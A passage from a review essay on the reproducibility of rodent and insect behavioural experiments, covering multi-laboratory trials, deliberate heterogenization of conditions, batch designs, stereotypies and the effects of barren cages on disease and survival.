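The 1999 trial did not compare its laboratories with others that had not matched their methods. *Systematic assessment of the replicability and generalizability of preclinical findings* (Arroyo-Araujo, Voelkl and colleagues, 2022), which Würbel also co-authored, made that comparison, and its results are the strongest evidence in favour of harmonization. Seven academic and commercial laboratories in Europe, Israel and the United States injected mice of the common strain C57BL/6J and measured how far they travelled in an open arena over 15 minutes. The main drug, MK-801, makes mice move more.

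In the first stage, the laboratories agreed on the strain and age of the mice, the drugs, and the length of the test, and did nearly everything else in their usual way. Their arenas were round or square, and white, grey or black. The light ranged from 20 to 350 lux, and the mice had from zero to 60 minutes to get used to the room. At the lower dose of MK-801, all seven laboratories found a significant increase in movement, but its size varied.

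At the higher dose, the mice moved more in all seven laboratories, but the increase was significant in only four. The researchers had expected this dose to have a stronger effect, so they had used fewer mice, 12 per laboratory instead of 28. Counting significant results can make laboratories seem to disagree when some had too few animals.

About a year later the laboratories repeated their local protocols and also ran a common one. It specified nine-week-old females, three to a cage, with the same cage size everywhere. After the mice had spent an hour in the room, a woman tested them in a white arena 28 centimetres square, lit at 50 lux. Another group of mice in each laboratory went through the same protocol, except that the researchers varied the lighting (20 or 80 lux) and the time of testing (early or late in the light phase). They then divided the variance in distance travelled, on a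 logarithmic scale, into parts.

| Part of the variance | Local protocols | Common protocol | Common protocol, light and time varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug's effect differs between laboratories | 0.042 (29%) | 0.006 (8%) | 0.011 (14%) |
| General level differs between laboratories | 0.054 (38%) | 0.016 (19%) | 0.024 (31%) |
| Mice differ within a laboratory and treatment | 0.048 (33%) | 0.063 (74%) | 0.042 (55%) |
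| Total | 0.144 | 0.086 | 0.076 |

The common protocol cut the variance in the drug's effect between laboratories to about a seventh, and the standard deviation to a little over a third. By a rough calculation with the formula from the worked example, an interval from one laboratory with 12 mice per group would contain the average effect across the seven laboratories about 44 per cent of the time under the local protocols and about 82 per cent of the time under the common protocol. The first figure is close to the 48 per cent in the stroke simulations.

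Harmonization worked by making the laboratories' results more similar to each other, although critics had warned that stricter control might make them differ more. The variance among mice given the same treatment in the same laboratory did not fall under the common protocol and was, if anything, slightly higher.

Varying the light and the time of testing brought no further improvement. The drug's effect differed between laboratories slightly more in the varied group than in the uniform one (0.011 against 0.006), but with seven laboratories this difference is too uncertain to show that the variation did harm. The result counts against a simple version of heterogenization, and Richter and colleagues' trials of deliberate variation, which used other factors, did not all succeed either. But neither light nor time of testing changed how far the mice ran or how they responded to MK-801, and varying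 something that has no influence on the treatment cannot imitate the unknown factors that make results differ between laboratories. Arroyo-Araujo and colleagues suggest that genetic variation is more likely to work. They also note that the varied conditions did not reduce precision, and that the result now applies to a wider range of light levels and testing times.

When each laboratory repeated its local protocol a year later, it got much the same result. The change of stage accounted for none of the variance directly and only about 1 per cent through changes in the drug's effect, while differences between laboratories in the drug's effect accounted for about 27 per cent. A laboratory could therefore have reproduced its own finding and still had an estimate far from the average of the seven. Repeating an experiment in the same building is a good way to detect chance findings, but it is a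 poor test of whether the result holds elsewhere.

The final stage tested clozapine, which reduces movement, in mice of both sexes. The pandemic had closed one of the animal facilities, so six laboratories took part. The higher dose reduced movement in all six, and the lower dose did so significantly in four. Among mice on the higher dose, the variance between laboratories fell from 1.16 under local protocols to 0.44 under the common one. The benefit of a common protocol therefore extended beyond MK-801.

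These results cover one strain, one of the simplest behaviours to measure, and drugs with large effects. Laboratories may find it harder to get consistent results for subtle changes in anxiety or memory. As Arroyo-Araujo and colleagues point out, the participating laboratories also had a strong interest in data quality, so others might follow a protocol less faithfully. Even under the common protocol, differences between laboratories accounted for about a quarter of the remaining variance. The 1999 and 2022 trials are compatible because careful matching can remove much of the disagreement between laboratories but not all of it.

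### Insects sent by post

Rodent laboratories differ in many ways, including their suppliers and breeding colonies, so differences between their results might come from the animals themselves. In *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior*, Mundinger, Schulz and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on three insect species in Münster, Bielefeld and Jena. They largely avoided this problem by sending animals from a single source to all three laboratories, which followed the same protocol for each experiment. Each laboratory had designed one of the experiments and was new to the other two.

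One experiment compared starved and fed larvae of the turnip sawfly. An experimenter picked up a larva with soft forceps, dropped it from five centimetres and timed how long it lay still, which may be a defence against predators. A camera later recorded how far the larvae crawled. Another experiment tested whether green and brown grasshoppers prefer backgrounds of their own colour. In the third, larvae and adults of the red flour beetle chose between flour rich in the beetles' defensive secretions and flour with very little of them.

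Four outcomes measured in three laboratories gave 12 results to compare with the averages. Ten agreed with the average on whether there was a significant effect, eight had an interval that contained the average size of the effect, and seven met both criteria. These counts somewhat overstate the agreement, because none of the laboratories found that grasshoppers preferred their own colour, so all three grasshopper results count as agreement even though the original study had found a preference. The researchers had changed that experiment by matching the brightness of the green and brown patches, and in 85 per cent of the observations the grasshoppers were not on the patches. Without the grasshopper results, four of the remaining nine agreed on both significance and size.

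The sawfly experiment produced a precise but local result. The laboratory that had developed the experiment found the clearest effect of starvation on how long larvae lay still. Its estimate on a logarithmic scale was −2.70, with an interval from −3.10 to −2.29. The average of the three laboratories was −1.67, well outside that interval. Fed larvae lay still for an average of 425 seconds in the first laboratory and 200 seconds in one of the others. That other laboratory's estimate, −1.17, was less precise, but its interval contained the three-laboratory average.

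Mundinger and colleagues expected the laboratory with the most experience of an experiment to reproduce it best. But for two of the three outcomes with an overall effect, a laboratory new to the experiment came closer to the average. This is weaker evidence against their expectation than it seems, because an average of only three laboratories is uncertain and the two newcomers contribute most of it. If the experienced laboratory detected a real effect more sensitively than the newcomers, it would look like the outlier.

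Although the laboratories shared the animals and the protocol, the size of the treatment effect differed significantly between them for all three outcomes. Its direction was always the same. The crawling distances, which software extracted from video, were the most consistent, with a significant effect in every laboratory. This fits the researchers' prediction that tests involving more handling would vary more, but a single comparison between two measures in one species is weak support. Because the experiments used insects, the problem of results differing between laboratories cannot be due only to something peculiar to mouse cages.

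### Single and group housing at four sites

Such a trial can test housing itself. *Laboratory conditions matter* (Mallien, Munk and colleagues, 2026) compared mice living alone with mice living in same-sex groups of four, at four German laboratories. The choice matters for welfare, because males in groups may fight and mice living alone may suffer from isolation. All the mice were C57BL/6NRj from the same litters at one breeder, and they reached the laboratories at five weeks of age. Each site planned to keep 12 males and 12 females alone, and 20 of each sex in groups.

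The laboratories matched their testing equipment and protocols, handling, time of testing and weekly cage changes. They deliberately kept their usual food, bedding, cage size, staff and background noise. Mallien and colleagues measured stress hormone products in the droppings, nest building, burrowing, body weight and behaviour in several standard tests, and looked for wounds and fighting.

The researchers expected females living alone to be at a clear disadvantage. Averaged over the four sites, the only behavioural difference was that females in groups built more complex nests, as judged by an expert who scored photographs without knowing the housing. On other measures, results differed between sites, sometimes in direction. In the forced swim test, which measures how long a mouse floats without trying to escape, living alone changed males' floating time by g = −0.95 at one site and g =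 +0.83 at another, where g is the difference between the two groups divided by the standard deviation among animals. Both results were statistically significant, so experimenters at the two sites could have published contradictory findings.

The effect of housing on females also varied between sites in an elevated maze with open and sheltered sections, a common test of anxiety. At one site, females living alone spent much less time in the open sections than those in groups (g = −1.36), and at another they spent somewhat more (g = 0.64, not significant on its own). Attacks were most common at one site, where even females fought, but wounds appeared only at a different site, on 55 per cent of the males in groups. The researchers there had to separate the mice in one cage after one was severely wounded.

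Some of this disagreement may come from cages rather than laboratories. Twenty males housed in groups of four fill only five cages, and mice in the same cage share a nest, a hierarchy and any aggressive cage-mate. When Mallien and colleagues analysed body weight in detail, the cage accounted for 42 per cent of the variance. For most behavioural tests, though, they treated each mouse as independent, which makes the intervals at each site too narrow if cage-mates resemble each other. They also examined many outcomes in eight combinations of site and sex, so a few significant results would turn up by chance. The pattern is strong enough to suggest that the sites differ, but the individual contrasts are less certain than their p-values imply.

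Mallien and colleagues conclude that each institution has to find the best housing for its own mice. This would follow only if the differences between sites persist, but each site ran the experiment once, in a single autumn. Voelkl and colleagues cite earlier work in which batches of mutant mice tested one after another in the same laboratory varied considerably. Repeating the experiment at each site, as Arroyo-Araujo and colleagues did when they found their laboratories consistent, would show whether the laboratory or the batch caused the differences.

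### Why the cause is hard to find

A trial in several laboratories can show that their results differ, and roughly by how much, but it is much less useful for finding out why. Laboratories differ in staff, food, noise, microbes, buildings and habits all at once, so in a trial with only four laboratories, dozens of differences could explain any given discrepancy.

Mallien and colleagues looked for likely causes of the differences between sites, with little success. Two sites used one feed and two used another, with different amounts of plant oestrogens, but the differences in results did not match the differences in feed, even for body weight. The site that most often departed from the others also had smaller cages, filter tops and bedding that was unusually good for building nests. Its staff, like those at one other site, were new to the elevated maze and the swim test. Any of these factors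 could have mattered, but the trial cannot separate their effects. Similarly, the common protocol of Arroyo-Araujo and colleagues worked across seven laboratories, but it changed the cages, the arena, the light, the handling and several other things at once, so the study did not show which changes were necessary.

To identify a cause, researchers must vary the suspected factor separately from the others. The study in Zurich and Helsinki separated the experimenter's influence from the laboratory's by sending the same two people to both cities. Without such a step, attributing a difference to gut microbes or a noisy corridor is a guess, even if a reasonable one.

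The evidence is weaker still on whether barren cages are to blame. In the common protocol of 2022, every mouse had one kind of enrichment, such as nesting material or a shelter. The mice in the four-site trial had bedding and nesting cotton, but the researchers left out rigid shelters because a dominant male might defend them. Neither trial compared barren cages with well-furnished ones. Comparing laboratories that all use bare cages would not show whether the cages are a problem, whether or not the results agreed. To test the effect of the cage, each laboratory has to keep some mice in barren housing and some in enriched housing, as Wolfer and colleagues did in three laboratories in 2004.

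## Experiments that vary conditions on purpose

Würbel proposed countering the standardization fallacy by deliberately varying conditions within each experiment, a practice researchers now call heterogenization. A laboratory can do this alone, whereas a trial in several laboratories needs partners, money and a common timetable. Since 2009 researchers have tried varying the age of the mice, their cages, the time and date of testing, the experimenter and the breeder.

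### How a heterogenized experiment works

Suppose a laboratory wants to test a drug on 24 mice and suspects that age affects the response. In a standardized experiment, all the mice would be 12 weeks old. In a heterogenized one, the experimenter might use eight mice each at 8, 12 and 16 weeks old, and give the drug to four in each age group. Voelkl and colleagues recommend this randomized block design, in which each age group is a block. If older mice run less whether or not they get the drug, that difference does not add to the noise.

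The worked example from Würbel's statistical argument shows how much this can help. There, a single laboratory's estimate varied around the average effect with variance τ² + 2s²/n, and τ² came from conditions that all the laboratory's mice shared. Suppose that age accounts for a share f of τ², and that the experimenter divides the mice equally among k ages that represent the range found in other laboratories. The variance is then roughly

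τ²(1 − f + f/k) + 2s²/n

Varying age averages out only the part of τ² that age accounts for. With 12 mice per group, τ = 0.8 and s = 1, a standardized laboratory's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.90. Using three age groups reduces it to 0.68 if age accounts for four-fifths of τ², but only to 0.85 if age accounts for one-fifth. If age changes how far all the mice run but not how they respond to the drug, it accounts for none of τ², and varying it does not improve the estimate.

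### From regrouped data to six laboratories

In 2009 Richter, Garner and Würbel tested the idea on data from a trial in which Wolfer and colleagues had compared strains of mice in three laboratories. They regrouped the results into uniform and mixed experiments, and the uniform ones gave spurious results more often. Other researchers objected that the analysis was retrospective and that deliberate variation might be impractical in a working laboratory.

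Richter, Garner and colleagues responded with a prospective test in *Systematic variation improves reproducibility of animal experiments* (2010). They compared the standardized and heterogenized designs across four replicate experiments in one laboratory, using 36 behavioural measures from three tests. Varying only two factors seemed enough to make the differences between strains almost perfectly reproducible.

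*Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior* then tried this in six laboratories that really differed. Each laboratory ordered 64 female mice of two strains, C57BL/6 and DBA/2, and ran the experiment twice. In the standardized version, every mouse was 12 weeks old at testing and had nesting material. In the heterogenized version, the mice were 8 or 16 weeks old and had either a shelter or climbing structures, which made four combinations. Each combination had one cage of four mice per strain. The laboratories shared a supplier, a test order and written protocols, but kept their own food, bedding, lighting, apparatus and staff. Three laboratories tested the mice in their active phase and three in their inactive phase.

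For most measures, the laboratories agreed on which strain scored higher but not on the size of the difference. For a few, they disagreed on which strain scored higher. On a raised ring-shaped maze, mice often stretch forward to investigate while keeping their hind paws in place. In the standardized version, DBA/2 mice did this more than C57BL/6 mice in Giessen and less in Munich, and the strains did not differ in Münster, Zürich or Utrecht.

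The researchers calculated an F-ratio for each of 29 measures, comparing how much the strain difference varied between laboratories with how much mice varied within them. A ratio of 1 would mean that the laboratories disagreed no more than expected by chance. The average ratio was about 6.3 in the standardized design and 4.8 in the heterogenized one. This improvement was barely significant (p = 0.049), and it was not significant once the analysis accounted for differences between blocks, including cage position in the rack (p = 0.076). In both designs, the strain difference varied significantly between laboratories for 24 of the 29 measures.

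Heterogenization made the mice within each laboratory more varied, as intended, but the laboratories still differed far more from one another. Richter and colleagues thought that age and cage furnishings might be poor factors to vary, or that the levels they chose were too similar. The mice had also spent only three weeks in their cages before testing.

### The dispute of 2013

Richter and colleagues had treated the 36 F-ratios in the 2010 study as independent evidence. In 2013 critics pointed out in *Nature Methods*, which had published the study, that they were not independent. A mouse exploring the edge of an arena cannot also be exploring its centre, and a bold mouse tends to be bold in every test. Counting such related measures separately, a mistake statisticians call pseudoreplication, can make a chance difference between the designs look like a consistent pattern.

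The critics obtained the original data from Richter and Würbel, grouped related measures, and repeated the comparison using supposedly independent measures. They found no detectable difference in reproducibility between the designs. The statistician Russell Wolfinger published a separate reanalysis in the same journal, and Würbel, Richter and Garner (2013) replied to it.

The same objection applies to the six-laboratory trial. Nearly all of the fall in its average F-ratio came from six closely related measures of how the mice explored a single new object, a pine cone. For those six, the average was 12.4 in the standardized design and 4.9 in the heterogenized one. For the other 23 measures, it was 4.75 and 4.74. The improvement was therefore large but mostly confined to one behaviour, and because the six measures cover the same few minutes of exploration, they are not much stronger evidence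 than one measure would be.

Another weakness of F-ratios is that their denominator is the variation among mice in the same laboratory, which heterogenization is meant to increase. The ratio can therefore fall even if the laboratories' estimates remain just as far apart. A lower ratio is still useful, because each laboratory will report a wider and less misleading interval, but it does not prove that the estimates have become more accurate.

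After the reanalysis, the 2010 study no longer supported the claim that varying two factors almost guarantees reproducible results. But the reanalysis did not show that heterogenization fails, because four replicates and a handful of independent measures give little chance of detecting a moderate benefit. Würbel's statistical argument also did not depend on this experiment. The critics worried that laboratories would trust heterogenization too early and run fewer replications as a result.

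### Varying the time of testing

In *Heterogenising study samples across testing time improves reproducibility of behavioural data*, Bodden, von Kortzfleisch and colleagues (2019) varied the time of day of testing, which laboratories often choose for convenience. They housed 24 C57BL/6J and 24 DBA/2N female mice three to a cage, and tested one mouse from each cage in the morning, one around noon and one in the late afternoon. The lights went off at nine in the morning, so only the morning session fell in the mice's resting phase.

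In several tests of anxiety and exploration, DBA/2N mice were more anxious and explored less than C57BL/6J mice in the morning, at noon or at both times, but not in the afternoon. In a maze that tested learning, differences between the strains or between trials appeared only in the morning. A laboratory that always tested in the afternoon could have concluded that the strains barely differ, and it would have got the same answer each time it repeated the experiment. Neither the light phase nor the mice's activity in their cages reliably predicted when the strains would differ, so the researchers could not have chosen a "correct" time in advance.

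Bodden and colleagues then used the same data to simulate replicate experiments. Each standardized replicate contained mice tested at one time of day, and each heterogenized replicate contained mice tested at two. The strain differences were significantly more consistent across the heterogenized replicates (p = 0.001). But the standardized replicates differed from each other mainly because the researchers had assigned them different testing times, so mixing the times was almost certain to make the replicates more similar. In the formula above, f was close to 1 by construction. The simulation also compared F-ratios for 20 behavioural measures as if they were independent, so the 2013 objection applies to it too. The evidence that the strain difference depends on the time of day is stronger than the evidence for how much mixing the times would help.

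A laboratory can also spread an experiment over months. Staff, noise, temperature and bedding change over time, and an experimenter who tests the mice in several batches samples these changes without having to know which of them matter. Von Kortzfleisch, Karp and colleagues (2020), in *Improving reproducibility in animal research by splitting the study population*, tried this in Münster with males of four mouse strains. Over a year and a half they ran four conventional experiments, testing nine mice per strain at one time, and another four in which they tested the same number of mice in three batches of three at different times.

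The four strains allowed six comparisons. Using batches made the results significantly more consistent across replicates in three of them, and made the estimates cover the overall effect significantly more often in two. In the remaining comparisons, the conventional design was already quite reproducible, so there was little to improve. Replicates disagreed significantly on individual measures in only 4 of 96 cases, about as many as chance would produce, but all four were in the conventional design. In two of them, both involving stress hormone products in the droppings, two conventional experiments found strain differences in opposite directions.

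This is the best evidence that a single laboratory can improve its results by varying conditions, because the researchers ran real replicate experiments. But all the replicates took place in one laboratory with one supplier, and the same person carried out nearly all the tests. Von Kortzfleisch and colleagues said the method still needed testing across laboratories.

### Analysing an experiment run in batches

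Batches only help if the analysis takes account of them. Karp, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *A multi-batch design to deliver robust estimates of efficacy*, worked out how to do this for cancer research at the drug company AstraZeneca. They gave mice with implanted tumours drugs meant to help the immune system attack the cancer. Results from these experiments vary so much that researchers often have to repeat them with large groups. Karp and colleagues instead ran three small batches, with six to eight mice per group in each, and estimated how fast the tumours grew.

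They used simulations to compare several ways of analysing such data. The simplest was to pool all the mice and ignore the batches, but this counted differences between batches as noise and so missed more real effects. A fixed-effect regression, which estimates the general level of each batch separately, missed the fewest. A random-effects regression also allows for the drug working better in some batches than in others. It performed about as well as the fixed-effect regression when the drug worked equally well in every batch, but missed more effects when the drug's effect varied.

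Karp and colleagues nevertheless recommended the random-effects regression for a robust estimate. It tests whether the drug would work on average in other batches like these three, whereas the fixed-effect regression tests whether it worked on average in these three. The random-effects regression requires an estimate of how much the drug's effect varies between batches, and three batches provide only three values for that estimate. In the simplest balanced version of this analysis, the average effect must be about 4.3 times its standard error to be significant with three batches, compared with about 2.6 times with six. An experimenter with a fixed number of mice therefore does better with many small batches than with a few large ones, although each extra batch adds work.

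Some laboratories may have to work in batches anyway, because mutant mice often breed slowly and become available only a few at a time. Karp and colleagues also note that mice on the same drug usually share a cage, because mice eat droppings and could otherwise take in each other's treatment. Any peculiarity of one cage can then look like an effect of the drug, unless the effect fails to appear in other batches.

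### Changing the experimenter or the breeder

The person who handles the mice seemed a promising factor to vary, since earlier work had found that experimenters strongly influenced measurements of pain. *Do multiple experimenters improve the reproducibility of animal studies?* (von Kortzfleisch, Ambrée and colleagues, 2022) tested this in Bern, Münster and Osnabrück. In each city, four people carried out the same comparison of two strains, one after another. The researchers treated one person's mice as the standardized experiment and combined a third of the mice from each of the other three people to make the heterogenized one. The experimenters did not know whose data would go into which design. To avoid the problem raised in 2013, the researchers analysed only 10 of their 20 measures, chosen because they were not highly correlated.

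Using several experimenters did not make results more consistent across laboratories. In one test, C57BL/6J mice reared up on their hind legs less often than DBA/2N mice in one laboratory and more often in another, whether one experimenter or several tested them. The researchers repeated the analysis with ten other ways of assigning experimenters to the designs, and the strain differences were significantly more consistent with several experimenters in only one of them.

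The laboratory accounted for 25 per cent of the variation in a typical measure and the experimenter for 5 per cent. Both figures include differences in the general level of behaviour as well as in the strain effect. The four experimenters worked one after another, so their 5 per cent also includes whatever else changed in the building between their turns. If three or four people working at different times add so little variation, batches in one laboratory probably cannot reproduce the differences between laboratories.

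Despite standardization, mice of the same strain, which are genetically almost identical, still varied a great deal when the same person tested them in the same laboratory. This variation was the largest component in six of the ten measures, accounting for 41 to 72 per cent of the total.

Researchers can also vary where the animals come from. *Using mice from different breeding sites fails to improve replicability of results* (Jaric, Voelkl and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in six laboratories in Bern and Zürich, using C57BL/6J males from six commercial breeding sites. Each laboratory bought 24 mice from one site for the standardized design and six from each of the other five for the heterogenized design. One woman carried out all the tests in every laboratory with the same equipment, and the researchers measured body weight, behaviour on a raised maze and blood composition.

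Mice from several breeding sites (the heterogenized group) were no more varied than mice from one. Their variance was larger in 45 of 84 comparisons and smaller in 39. Differences between laboratories accounted for 15.3 per cent of the variance in both designs. Across all the measures together, breeding site alone explained 4.0 per cent of the variation, and laboratory explained 11.2 per cent.

Jaric and colleagues had expected more, because their earlier work had shown that mice reared in different research facilities differ in traits ranging from molecules to behaviour. They suggest that conditions are much more similar across commercial breeders than across research institutions. The six sites also belonged to only three companies.

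The experiment shows that breeding site had little effect on the mice's average weight, behaviour and blood. It did not include a treatment, so a drug could still work differently in mice from different breeders. Breeding site could be a useful factor to vary in a study of infection, as the *Salmonella* experiments suggest, even if it is a poor one in a study of anxiety.

### Recording mice in their home cages

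Some researchers would rather change how they measure behaviour than which conditions they vary. In home-cage monitoring, sensors or cameras record mice continuously for days or weeks in the cage where they live, so nobody has to move them to an unfamiliar maze. In *Home cage-based phenotyping in rodents*, an editorial introducing eight studies, Lewejohann, Stiedl and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach on the grounds that handling and a strange arena are stressful, that a ten-minute test captures only a fraction of the day, and that the experimenter's presence adds variation that is hard to control.

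This approach addresses the problem that Bodden and colleagues found. Recording a mouse around the clock provides data for the morning, noon and afternoon, so the experimenter can check whether a strain difference depends on the time of day without using more animals. Long recordings also cover conditions that change from week to week. One of the eight studies followed a colony for 18 months and found that the mice's activity changed with the weekly cleaning of their cages, which could easily distort a short test on a fixed weekday.

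A laboratory could change its results just by switching the software it uses to measure behavior. One study compared two computer programs with manual scoring of grooming in mice. One program agreed well with human observers on how long the mice groomed but not on the number of bouts, and the other overestimated grooming time in mice that groomed little. In another study, two automated systems gave similar daily activity profiles once the researchers had put the data on a common scale.

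Lewejohann and colleagues expect home-cage monitoring to become the standard for behavioural neuroscience, though they do not report a trial of whether laboratories agree better when they use it. One of them worked for the cage manufacturer Tecniplast until the end of 2025. In the experiments with experimenters and breeders, laboratories still differed when the same woman tested all the mice with the same equipment, which gives some reason for caution. Taking people out of the test would not remove the effects of food, noise, microbes and the cage itself. Lewejohann and colleagues acknowledge the problem of the cage, asking whether life in a small standardized one represents the biology of the species, and point out that monitoring also works in larger and more natural enclosures.

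### Why the choice of factor matters

| Factor varied | Trial | Where the replicates took place | Effect on reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and housing | Richter and colleagues, 2010 | One laboratory | Large at first, not detectable after reanalysis |
| Age and cage furnishings | Richter and colleagues, 2011 | Six laboratories | Small, nearly all from one test |
| Time of day | Bodden and colleagues | One laboratory, simulated replicates | Clear, but partly built into the simulation |
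| Date of testing | von Kortzfleisch and colleagues, 2020 | One laboratory | Better in three of six strain comparisons |
| Experimenter | von Kortzfleisch and colleagues, 2022 | Three laboratories | None detected |
| Breeding site | Jaric and colleagues | Six laboratories | None detected |

The clearest gains came when researchers repeated the experiment in the same laboratory, and the formula for the heterogenized design helps to explain why. If the experimenter accounts for 5 per cent of the variation and the laboratory for 25, the experimenter accounts for about a sixth of the variation between standardized experiments. Dividing the work among three people would reduce that variation by about 11 per cent. The same calculation for five breeding sites gives about 21 per cent. These figures are rough because they are based on general levels of behaviour as well as on treatment effects, but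 improvements this small would be almost impossible to detect with three or six laboratories.

A useful factor must change the effect of the treatment and differ between the laboratories that might repeat the experiment. Time of day affected the differences in anxiety between strains. But in the seven-laboratory trial by Arroyo-Araujo and colleagues, the time of testing made no difference to how mice responded to the drug MK-801. No single factor is therefore likely to suit every experiment, and a laboratory often cannot tell which one to vary until someone has studied the treatment under different conditions.

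Broad factors avoid some of this guesswork because many conditions change together. The date of testing is one such factor, and the laboratory is a much stronger one, as the stroke simulations by Voelkl and colleagues showed. Genetic variation is another candidate. In an experiment with grasses and legumes grown together in small containers, it made the results from different laboratories more alike. Mouse researchers have not yet shown the same in a comparable trial.

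The six-laboratory trial may also have been a weaker test of housing than it seems. Every cage contained at least one paper tissue, and the heterogenized design compared a shelter with a climbing frame, which the mice received only at five or thirteen weeks of age. Comparing mice raised in bare cages with mice raised in well-furnished ones would provide a much stronger contrast.

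## Comparisons of animals from barren and enriched cages

To test the abnormal-animal argument, researchers have to compare animals from barren cages with similar animals from enriched ones, which multi-laboratory trials have rarely done. Some of the existing comparisons concern stereotypies and what they may reveal about the brain, but more concern disease and lifespan.

### How stereotypies develop

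A mouse that bar-mouths holds a bar of the cage lid in the gap between its front and back teeth and chews on it. Other mice flip backwards off the wall, spin while hanging from the lid by their forepaws, or repeatedly trace the same route across the lid. In *Effect of Cage-Induced Stereotypies on Measures of Affective State and Recurrent Perseveration*, Novak, Bailoo and colleagues (2016) counted bar-mouthing as a stereotypy if it lasted at least three seconds, and the other movements if a mouse repeated them at least three times in a row.

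Würbel's explanation, that these movements begin as ordinary behaviour the cage thwarts, is common. Jumping and bar-mouthing, for example, may start as attempts to escape or find cover and can become a fixed routine when repeated over weeks. Novak and colleagues list other explanations, including too little stimulation, an attempt to cope with a bad environment, and a fault in the nervous system. More than one of these explanations could be true.

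Stereotypies usually develop in barren housing. Novak and colleagues needed mice with stereotypies, so they left out nesting material, which they say reduces stereotypies considerably. They kept 80 C57BL/6 and 80 CD-1 females in pairs with only wood chips as bedding. They found only three C57BL/6 mice without a stereotypy, compared with 14 CD-1 mice.

Bailoo and colleagues, however, compared four types of housing and found that mice with nesting material, or nesting material plus a shelter and tunnel, did not consistently perform fewer stereotypies than mice with bedding alone. Only the largest enclosure, which had ladders, a hammock and coconuts, greatly reduced stereotypies, and it did so in both strains. Housing therefore strongly affects stereotypies, but it is less clear how much modest improvements help.

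### Whether stereotypic animals have trouble stopping

The basal ganglia contain a direct pathway, which helps to start actions, and an indirect pathway, which helps to hold them back. The chemical messenger dopamine adjusts the balance between them. If barren housing shifts this balance towards the direct pathway, an animal may find it hard to suppress an action once it is triggered. This would explain why a mouse keeps chewing a bar. The same mouse should also repeat itself in tests unrelated to its cage, a tendency called recurrent perseveration.

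Joseph Garner and Georgia Mason tested this prediction in caged bank voles in 2002. *The influences of standard laboratory cages on rodents* (Sherwin, 2004) reports that voles that did more bar-mouthing also gave more inappropriate, repeated responses in tests of cognition and activity. Garner and Mason suggested that a single fault in suppressing responses caused both. They warned that stereotypy, such as bar-mouthing, "might well represent a potential confound in many behavioural experiments".

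Garner developed the warning in the *ILAR Journal* in 2005. Animals with stereotypies could make results less valid if their brains work abnormally. They could also make results less reliable, because only some animals in a group develop stereotypies, and harder to replicate, because the number of such animals differs between laboratories.

Garner and colleagues later found the same link in C57BL/6 mice, using a guessing game with 100 choices per mouse. Novak and colleagues then used the game with 80 choices. The mouse leaves a start box and enters one of two compartments, one of which contains a chocolate pellet. A computer program makes the pellet more likely to be on the side the mouse has recently chosen less often. If the mouse went right on 14 of the last 20 trials, the pellet is on the left with a probability of 70 per cent. The mouse therefore gets the most pellets by choosing each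 side equally often, in any order. A perseverative mouse repeats patterns, such as long runs on one side, so its last three choices help to predict the next one.

Novak and colleagues analysed 44 CD-1 and 40 C57BL/6 mice. Mice with more stereotypies did not have higher perseveration scores in either strain. But C57BL/6 mice that did more route-tracing made more runs of four choices on the same side, and mice with more of these runs found the pellet less often. Bar-mouthing, the behaviour that Garner and Mason had studied in voles, was not related to these runs.

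The result weakens the case for a general link but does not refute it. By a rough calculation, a sample of about 40 mice gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4 and a lower chance of detecting a weaker one, so the researchers could easily have missed a weak link. The mice also all lived in bare cages, so comparing them with one another would not have revealed an impairment that the cage caused in all of them to much the same degree.

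Novak and colleagues cite studies in which CD-1 mice, deer mice and mink from barren cages were more perseverative than those from enriched cages, but also one study of CD-1 mice and one of mink in which they weren't. Researchers have found more perseveration in parrots, horses, bears and blue tits with more stereotypies, but not in starlings that flip backwards or trace routes.

Würbel's 2002 claim that cage stereotypies reflect a malfunction of the basal ganglia may therefore hold for some strains and some forms of stereotypy. Bar-chewing alone does not show that a particular mouse has such a malfunction.

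Stereotypies are also an uncertain guide to mood. People in a bad mood tend to interpret ambiguous things negatively, and researchers look for a similar bias in animals. Novak and colleagues trained mice in a maze where two arms led to chocolate and darkness and two others led to bright light and noise, then opened four new arms between them. Among CD-1 mice that flipped backwards, those that flipped more avoided the new arms more, which suggests a negative bias, though there were only nine such mice. The researchers found no sign of this in mice that bar-mouthed or spun, or in any C57BL/6 mice.

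An earlier experiment with the same kind of maze, *An Exploration Based Cognitive Bias Test for Mice*, linked higher levels of stereotypy in general to avoiding the ambiguous arms. Mice with more stereotypy still learned to tell the good arms from the bad ones as well as other mice did, so an experimenter could miss the abnormality in a simple learning test.

### Illness and death in conventional cages

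The largest body of evidence on abnormality concerns health. *Conventional laboratory housing increases morbidity and mortality in research rodents* (Cait, Cait and colleagues, 2022) combined 214 studies from 165 articles, covering 6,495 mice and rats. Mason, who had worked with Garner on the voles, led the group at the University of Guelph in Canada.

Cait and colleagues reasoned that if bare cages cause chronic stress, they should worsen the diseases that stress worsens in people. They registered their plan in advance and searched more than 10,000 publications for studies that compared rodents kept long term in conventional and enriched cages. Both groups had to have the same kind of company, so that the researchers would not mistake the effects of isolation for those of a bare cage.

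Experimenters had induced most of the diseases, for example by injecting tumour cells. The table gives the difference between the groups for each disease, in standard deviations. A positive number means that the conventionally housed animals were worse off. The last column converts the difference into the chance that a randomly chosen animal from a conventional cage is worse off than a randomly chosen animal from an enriched one, assuming that both groups are normally distributed with the same spread. If housing had no effect, this chance would be 50 per cent.

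| Disease | Studies | Standardized difference (95% interval) | Chance that the conventionally housed animal is worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 72 | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.88) | 69% |
| Cardiovascular disease | 10 | 0.72 (0.35 to 1.09) | 69% |
| Stroke | 56 | 0.87 (0.59 to 1.15) | 73% |
| Signs of anxiety | 28 | 0.91 (0.56 to 1.25) | 74% |
| Signs of depression | 26 | 1.24 (0.98 to 1.49) | 81% |

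In 38 studies, animals in conventional cages also had a 48 per cent higher risk of dying at any given time (95 per cent interval 25 to 74). The increase was similar whether or not experimenters had given the animals a disease. In the 15 studies that allowed an estimate, median survival was about 9 per cent shorter in conventional cages. Cait and colleagues point out that better housing lengthened median survival more than resveratrol does (4.1 per cent), a compound studied for its effects on ageing.

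In stroke experiments, conventional housing made much less difference to the amount of dead brain tissue (0.39) than to performance on most tests of movement and memory. Cait and colleagues think this is because experimenters often put both groups alone in bare cages for the first 24 hours after the stroke, when most of the tissue dies, and housed them differently during recovery.

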